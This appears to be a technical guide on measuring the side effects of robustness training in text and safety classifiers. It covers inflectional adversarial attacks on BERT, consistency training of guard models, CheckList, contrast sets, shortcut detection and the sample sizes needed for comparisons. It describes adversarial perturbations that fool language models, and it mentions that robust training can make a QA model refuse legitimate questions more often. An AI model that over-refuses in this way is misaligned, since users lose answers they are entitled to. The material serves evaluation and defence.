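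Second-language speakers and speakers of some dialects often use different word endings. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) studied this part of the problem in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*. Their program, Morpheus, tries the other inflected forms of each noun, verb and adjective in a text and keeps the form that most increases the model's loss. It changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" BERT answered "2018" to the original question but gave no answer to the changed one.

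The researchers tested models for translation and for answering questions about a passage, so their results apply only indirectly to classifiers. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, had an F1 of 87.7 on a set of questions, some of which had no answer in the passage. Random inflections lowered it to 85.5, and the Morpheus attack lowered it to 73.3. The researchers then trained the model further on four inflected versions of each example, choosing each ending in proportion to how often it had occurred in successful attacks. After four passes through this data, F1 was 84.7 under a new attack and 87.1 on unchanged questions.

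On unchanged questions that had an answer, F1 fell from 88.5 to 86.2, a larger loss than on all unchanged questions together. The model must therefore have improved on questions without an answer, which suggests that it had become more likely to reply that there was none. A public system with this tendency would refuse more often to answer legitimate questions. The loss on unchanged text was also larger in translation. After one pass through the data, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 43.2 to 39.8 on unchanged text and rose from 20.6 to 31.4 under attack.

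Tan and colleagues asked raters whether a person could have written the changed sentences. General raters considered about 95% of them plausible, while native speakers from the United States rejected 14% of the questions and 9% of the sentences for translation. Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for nearly half of the implausible cases. The researchers acknowledge that Morpheus finds endings that mislead the model, and these may differ from the errors second-language speakers make.

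Synthetic inflections are a poor substitute for real dialect because a dialect follows its own rules, whereas Morpheus can change each ending independently. A toxicity classifier may also react to words rather than endings. HateCheck includes an affectionate sentence in which a Black speaker uses a reclaimed slur to mean "friends", and changing the sentence's verb endings would not teach a classifier that meaning. Sabadin and colleagues report that the small Qwen3Guard model flagged 52% of the harmless cases with reclaimed slurs.

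Testing on real texts avoids the problem of artificial grammar. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English, selected using another model's dialect labels with a confidence above 80%. The two sets may also differ in subject and in how many tweets are really toxic, so a difference in flagging rates may not reflect a difference in false positives. Measuring false positives requires people to label the tweets for toxicity.

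### Safety classifiers trained on paraphrases

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a moderation or safety classifier on paraphrases or dialect and then reported false positives for different groups. The closest is *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), which trained six guard models to give consistent scores to paraphrases. Before this training, one of the models rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." 98% safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." 41% safe.

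A language model wrote several paraphrases of each text, and the same model rejected those that changed the meaning. Training then moved the safety scores p₁ to p_n of a set of paraphrases towards a common target p̂ by minimising their average distance from it:

(|p₁ − p̂| + … + |p_n − p̂|) / n

This loss contains no human label, so the choice of target determines whether a model becomes more accurate or just more uniform. Using the average score as the target often gave the fewest label flips, where a paraphrase changes the verdict. But this was partly because it pushed scores towards "safe", and some models no longer gave any text a confidently unsafe score. Across the three smaller models, accuracy on human-labelled replies fell by a relative 1.3%.

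Pinneri and Louizos therefore set the target according to how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, and if a few look much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are evenly spread, the target is slightly below the middle. With this rule, the average flip rate fell by between 45% and 81%, depending on the model, and accuracy improved in five of the six models.

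The results were less consistent when the paraphrases imitated styles that the training had not included, such as Shakespearean English, legal language and pirate talk. After training, all six models were less likely to change their verdict when a text they had confidently classified as unsafe was paraphrased in these styles. But three of them became more likely to flag paraphrases of texts they had confidently classified as safe. The rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian model, for example, and from 6.5% to 10.0% in the larger Llama Guard. These are not false positive rates, because the original texts were counted as safe based on the model's own scores, and some may have been harmful.

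One example from the larger Llama Guard shows how consistency training can create a false positive. Before training, the model gave "Don't let anyone in." a safety score of 0.21 and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access." a score of 0.90. After training, the scores were 0.12 and 0.44, so the model now classified both as unsafe. The second sentence is harmless in most contexts, and the model had classified it correctly until training lowered its score towards that of the first.

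## How to measure the side effects before adopting a method

Pinneri and Louizos could trace the new error on "Prevent any unauthorized access." to the training because they had scored the sentence both before and after it. A developer can make the same kind of comparison for all the texts that matter, in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and a robust one on the same data, with several random seeds each, and choose the final version of both by the same rule.
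2. List the features that might gain or lose influence, and the changes of meaning that the classifier has to notice.
3. Decide how large a loss on each test would be acceptable.
4. Test both models on the same texts.
5. Compare the results with the limits, then adopt, change or reject the method.

The selection rule matters because training produces many versions of a model and a developer keeps only one. The FreeLB comparison used different rules for the two models, which may have exaggerated the losses. A difference in training length can also distort a comparison. If augmentation adds four changed copies of each text, the robust model trains on five times as many texts per epoch, so the ordinary model should train for the same number of updates as the robust one.

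The list in step 2 can start from the permitted transformations. Training on synonyms may reduce the influence of words that have synonyms, so the list should include edits that replace those words with their opposites. It should also include features that no transformation alters, such as length, topic and punctuation, because the classifier may come to rely on them more. The developer also has to decide how much influence each feature should have, since a feature such as a rating can have a real effect on the label.

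A developer who sets the limit on acceptable loss after the test can easily adjust it to fit the results. A small test will rarely find a significant difference, so the lack of one is not a good reason to accept a method. It is safer to accept a method only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies within the limit. The developer should also name a few decisive tests in advance, because a harmless method put through 20 tests at the 5% level will, on average, show one significant difference by chance.

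### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to organise the list with CheckList, a table whose rows are language abilities, such as negation or tolerance of typing errors, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple texts with known labels. An invariance test changes a text without changing its label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional test checks that a change moves the prediction in a known direction. The last two types need no human labels, because they compare two predictions.

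The researchers tested three commercial sentiment services in 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film-review sentences. The table gives failure rates on four of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place name swapped (invariance) | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Negative phrase added (directional) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
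| "The food is not poor." (functionality) | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." (functionality) | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

An ordinary test set would have missed some of these errors. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the tests in which the negation came at the end.

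A classifier trained for invariance could pass the directional test in the table by ignoring the added phrase, because the test counts a failure only if a phrase such as "You are lame." makes the sentiment more positive by over 0.1. To detect obstinate errors, a directional test must require a new label or a minimum change in the score. Ribeiro and colleagues required a new label in a test of duplicate-question detection. They changed a person's name in only one question of a pair, so the two were no longer duplicates. BERT failed 35.1% of these tests and RoBERTa 30.1%.

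Template tests are also limited by what the tester thinks to check. The commercial services passed a simple fairness test by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman." as neutral, but the researchers warn that passing does not make them fair. A list of abilities seems to help people think of more tests. In a study with 18 participants, those who received the list and the templates wrote an average of 13.5 tests in two hours and found 6.2 notable errors, compared with 5.8 tests and 2.2 errors for those without help. The approach is still in use, for example in *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025), which applies software testing to language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

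### Contrast sets

Contrast sets, which revealed the losses from FreeLB, consist of real texts and small edits of them that usually change the label. Real texts contain several cues at once, unlike the simple sentences that templates produce. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that experts write the edits without looking at a model's predictions. The paper calls a model consistent on a set only if it labels the original and every edit correctly.

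The experts wrote one edited version of each of 488 IMDB reviews. BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the pairs. People scored about the same on the originals (94.3%) and the edits (93.9%), so BERT's accuracy did not drop simply because the edited reviews were harder to read.

These figures also give a rate of obstinate errors. When the two texts in a pair have opposite labels and there are only two possible labels, a classifier that gets the original right and the edited version wrong has kept its prediction. The share of pairs where this happens is accuracy on the originals minus consistency. If the 93.8% accuracy holds for the originals of the edited reviews, BERT made obstinate errors on about 16% of the pairs.

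Most edits took one to three minutes, so a set of 1,000 takes 17 to 50 hours of expert work. Gardner and colleagues also note that contrast sets can reveal a fault but cannot show that a model has none, because no one can edit a text in every possible way. The edits should come from people who know the task but did not design the training transformations. Otherwise, the test edits may follow the same habits as those transformations.

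### Transformations held out of training

A robust model will usually do well on the kinds of change it trained on. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) train models on CheckList-style tests, leaving out a single behaviour, a whole ability such as negation, or one of the three test types. They then test each model on the part they left out.

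In experiments on sentiment analysis, duplicate question detection and reading comprehension, training on the tests greatly improved results for behaviours the model had seen, but results on unseen behaviours and ordinary test data could get worse. Some models passed the tests but failed badly on ordinary data. Mixing ordinary texts into the training prevented this and also raised scores on unseen behaviours.

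The same design works for invariance training. A developer who trains a model on synonym replacements can test it on synonyms left out of the training list, then on another transformation such as paraphrasing, and finally on changes of meaning. Poor results on the new synonyms suggest that the model has memorised particular replacements. Poor results only on paraphrases suggest that it has learned to ignore synonym replacements but not other changes of wording. The changes of meaning are needed to detect obstinate errors, which the other two tests don't measure.

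### Error rates by group

The developer should report the false positive rate and the false negative rate for each group, not just the gaps between groups. Those gaps can shrink because the classifier misses more harmful text in every group.

Average accuracy can be high even when a model does poorly on some groups of comments. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the CivilComments dataset into 16 cells, by label (toxic or harmless) and by which of eight identities a comment mentions. An ordinary BERT model had an average accuracy of 92.6%, but only 59.0% in its worst cell. The worst-cell figure alone does not show whether a model flags harmless comments or misses toxic ones. They also paired BERT with a small shortcut-only model, as they had on MNLI. When the shortcuts mostly concerned identities, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones, for every identity, than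 when the shortcuts were a list of insults.

A test that compares errors across groups requires group labels and enough texts from each group. It can show that errors have shifted from one group to another, but not which feature caused the shift.

### Three ways to measure feature reliance

Attribution methods such as LIME score each word's contribution to a prediction. The scores are quick to compute and cover every word, but different methods can rank the words of one text differently. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested four classes of method on partly artificial data, where they had planted shortcuts so that they knew which features mattered most. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly on BERT and LSTM models even when the shortcut was simple, while a method with a reputation for being too simplistic worked very well for BERT.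 Before using an attribution method, a developer can plant a known shortcut and check whether the method scores it highly.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is a name, from a network's internal representations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a probe that recognised names from BERT's representations with 96.7% accuracy, yet BERT models trained to classify sentiment and detect duplicate questions handled names badly in the CheckList tests.

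Comparing a word's nearest neighbours before and after training can also reveal a change in representations without a probe. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) does this for RoBERTa, using Amazon reviews selected so that "movie" occurred mainly in negative ones. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music", and afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". The paper also scores how far the sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours shifted. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on unselected ones. For "film", which had no such link to the label, it was 0.03 in both cases.

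The score was less reliable at detecting unknown shortcuts. In each of three datasets, only five or six of the ten words it ranked highest were spurious. The score is also hard to interpret after invariance training, which may move words closer together by design.

Intervening means changing the text and measuring how the output changes, which is how the first section defined feature reliance. The simplest intervention deletes or swaps one word. This tests the model's behaviour directly, but a deletion can make the text ungrammatical, and the model may respond to that rather than to the missing word. Other words in the text can also shrink the effect. In the toy classifier, deleting "good" from "the movie was good" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.22, but only by 0.08 if the review also contains "excellent", although the weight of "good" is the same. A comparison of the ordinary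 and robust models should therefore use the same edits of the same texts.

Researchers can also intervene on a whole dataset. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted cues in training data and then reversed the link between cue and label in a second test set. In texts labelled with one of four emotional states, they added "honestly" to every text labelled "excitement", to none labelled "neutral", and to a third of the texts in one intermediate class and two-thirds in the other. BERT's accuracy was 91.4% on test data with the same pattern and 20.3% on test data with the reverse pattern. With formal and casual style as the cue, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 30.2%. They also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

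A developer can use a planted cue to test whether invariance training shifts a classifier's reliance from some features to others. The cue should predict the label in the training data and be unaffected by the permitted transformations. For example, a sentence could name a country in texts with one label and a city in texts with the other. The developer trains one model with invariance training and one without, then tests both on data where the cue is paired with the opposite label. If the invariance-trained model loses more accuracy than the ordinary one, it relies more on the cue. The test covers only planted cues, so it cannot detect shortcuts that were already in the data.

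### UNMASK

UNMASK, a 2026 program by Ravuru and Srivastava, is designed to find existing shortcuts. It proposes candidate patterns, filters them by their statistical link to a label, and edits them out of texts to test whether a model uses them.

For MNLI, the program showed GPT-4o 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels. GPT-4o proposed surface patterns, such as "the two sentences share more than two words", and wrote each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each piece of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote any that did not. After the program removed duplicates and faulty code, 172 of the 625 candidates remained.

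The statistical filter then split the examples into two parts. A pattern had to be significantly associated with a label in the first part, after correcting for the large number of tests, and again in the second. Its odds ratio had to be at least 1.5, so the odds of the label were at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. The filter also excluded patterns that were too common or predicted the label poorly. The program ranked the rest by strength, frequency and precision, and kept the top ten.

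These ten patterns exist in the data, but a model may not use them. A quick screening test takes examples that contain a pattern but don't have its usual label, and checks whether the model still predicts that label unusually often. Both models did so for all ten patterns. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences. Code confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the label was still correct. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

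This rule produced the counts of nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the verdicts were the same for all three seeds. The table shows six of the patterns. The drops are averages over seeds and appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop after removal (points) | Text pairs | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | yes | yes |
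| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | yes | yes |
| "Is" or "there" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | yes | no |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | contradicts | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | no | no |

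The last pattern in the table, which has the highest odds ratio, is only weak evidence that a model can ignore a strong correlation. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for one of the patterns that BERT does use. But only 27 text pairs were available, which gave the test a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

RoBERTa's negative results also vary in strength. Removing the "is" and "no" pattern had an effect close to zero (p = 0.91). For opposite absolutes, the effect was in the same direction as BERT's, but 47 pairs were too few to tell whether it was real (p = 0.17).

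A human reviewer found that only 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label. If a text contained several patterns, the program tried to remove them together, so the drop for one pattern can include the effect of others. For example, the three patterns based on shared words overlap heavily. UNMASK also can't find topics, styles or other features that are hard to express in code.

In the sentiment datasets IMDB and SST-2, UNMASK found ten word patterns each, such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent". It had enough text to test eight of the patterns from IMDB and five from SST-2, and removing them changed BERT's output by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right outcome, because such words are part of what the task measures and are not shortcuts. But the result does not show that BERT ignores these words, because the edited review must still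 be positive, and its other positive wording can keep the prediction the same. UNMASK therefore cannot detect whether invariance training has made a model rely less on core features. Detecting that requires edits that change the label.

A person also has to decide which patterns are spurious. On CivilComments, BERT used all ten patterns that the program selected. Six involved names of religious, ethnic or sexual groups, but the largest drop, 66.8 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence of toxicity.

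A developer could measure a side effect by running the same edited texts through an ordinary model and a robust one, then comparing how much each model's performance drops. A larger drop in the robust model would mean that it relies more on the pattern that the edits changed. One full run for MNLI cost about $10 in language model fees, and developers can reuse the edited texts for every model and seed.

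### Why good calibration is not enough

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the texts to which it assigns 80% confidence. Expected calibration error is based on groups of predictions with similar confidence. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy in these groups, with larger groups counting more.

A classifier can have a low calibration error and still rely entirely on a shortcut. Suppose it uses only one marker, which predicts the label correctly in 90% of texts, and always reports 90% confidence. Its calibration error is zero. If the correlation reverses in deployment, accuracy falls to 10% while confidence stays at 90%, and the calibration error rises to 0.80.

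Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for reliance on shortcuts combined with low calibration error in five pretrained models on eight classification datasets. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if one of its three most important words, according to attribution scores, was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, 97.2% of BERT's predictions were based on shortcuts by this definition, and its calibration error was 0.01. On a test of grammatical acceptability, BERT's figures were 66.7% and 0.11.

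Their results suggest that a low calibration error does not rule out reliance on shortcuts, so it cannot replace the other tests. They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their data do not fully support this. On a dataset of question types, BERT had a calibration error of 0.39 even though 97.4% of its predictions counted as shortcuts. Their definition of a shortcut also includes words that a sentiment classifier should use, such as "awesome" in a positive review.

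### How many texts

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT rose from about 57% to 63% on MNLI after SAFER training. The number of texts needed to detect such a rise depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂. If each model gets its own random sample of texts, the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 0.57 and 0.63, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.478 / 0.0036, or about 1,040 texts per model. A rise from 57% to 59% would require about 9,500, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

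Testing both models on the same texts usually takes fewer. Some texts are hard for both models and others easy for both, and these tell us nothing about the difference. Only texts on which one model errs and the other does not are informative. If D is the share of such texts and d is the difference between the error rates, the number needed is approximately

n = 7.84 · (D − d²) / d²

If the robust model alone errs on 13% of texts and the ordinary model alone errs on 7%, then D is 0.20, d is 0.06, and about 430 texts are enough. If D is 0.10, 210 are enough. If the two models' errors are unrelated, D is 0.48 and the formula gives 1,040 again. A pilot test on about 100 texts can give a rough value for D.

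A comparison of attack success rates should include only texts that both models classify correctly before editing. It is also better to prepare one fixed set of edits than to let an attack search for different edits against each model, because both models are then tested on the same pairs of original and edited texts.

### Why seeds count separately

Testing on more texts gives a more precise error rate for one trained model, but it does not show how much that rate would change if the developer retrained the model with a different seed. Suppose error rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the method has no effect, the difference between one ordinary and one robust model still has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A gap of 6 points or more in either direction would then occur by chance about one time in six, even with 10,000 test texts.

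The developer should calculate one error rate per seed and base the comparison of methods on the spread of those rates, because running three models on 1,000 texts doesn't produce 3,000 independent results. In the three BERT runs by Chen and colleagues, the robust method, SAFER, was less predictable than ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 1.55 points compared with 0.14. Treating each run as one observation gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points for the rise of 5.9 points. The rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain with only three runs.

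### A worked decision for a toxicity filter

Suppose a forum wants its toxicity filter to catch insults that users disguise with misspellings and synonyms. The developer trains five ordinary and five robust models, and sets the thresholds on separate data so that both kinds flag 6% of all harmless comments. This prevents the robust models from catching more disguised insults just by flagging more comments of every kind.

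The limits are based on what the forum can tolerate. Each day it receives 20,000 harmless comments that mention gay people, and its moderators can review 400 additional wrong flags among them, or 2%. All the figures below are invented, and the intervals include variation across both texts and seeds.

| Test (invented results) | Ordinary | Robust | Change in points (95% interval) | Limit set in advance | Result |
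|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised toxic comments missed | 40% | 18% | −22 (−26 to −18) | fall of at least 10 | pass |
| Other toxic comments missed | 20% | 21% | +1 (0 to +2) | rise of at most 3 | pass |
| Harmless comments mentioning gay people, flagged | 12% | 17% | +5 (+3 to +7) | rise of at most 2 | fail |
| Toxic comments about gay people, missed | 22% | 20% | −2 (−5 to +1) | rise of at most 3 | pass |
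| Comments edited from harmless to toxic, not flagged | 24% | 27% | +3 (−1 to +7) | rise of at most 5 | undecided |
| Verdict changed by paraphrases held out of training | 15% | 11% | −4 (−6 to −2) | no rise | pass |

The developer should not adopt this version. Its benefit is large, but it would flag about 1,000 more harmless comments a day that mention gay people, and even the lower end of the interval is above the limit. Because the filters flag the same share of harmless comments overall, the robust one must be flagging fewer harmless comments on other subjects. This suggests that it relies more on identity words. To check, the developer can replace "gay" with "straight" in these comments and see whether the robust models' scores change more than the ordinary models' scores.

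If they do, the developer could reasonably try a weak penalty on differences between identity words next, since Garg and colleagues found that it narrowed the gaps in both kinds of error. The developer then has to retrain all five robust models and test them on new texts, because the old texts have already influenced the design.

The result for edited comments is undecided because the interval includes rises above 5 points. Suppose this test used 400 pairs. If the rise stays at 3 points and most of the uncertainty comes from the texts, it would take more than 1,600 pairs to bring the upper end of the interval below 5. At one to three minutes per edit, the additional 1,200 would take 20 to 60 hours. This version failed the test on harmless comments, which is enough to reject it, so the extra editing can wait until a version passes that test.
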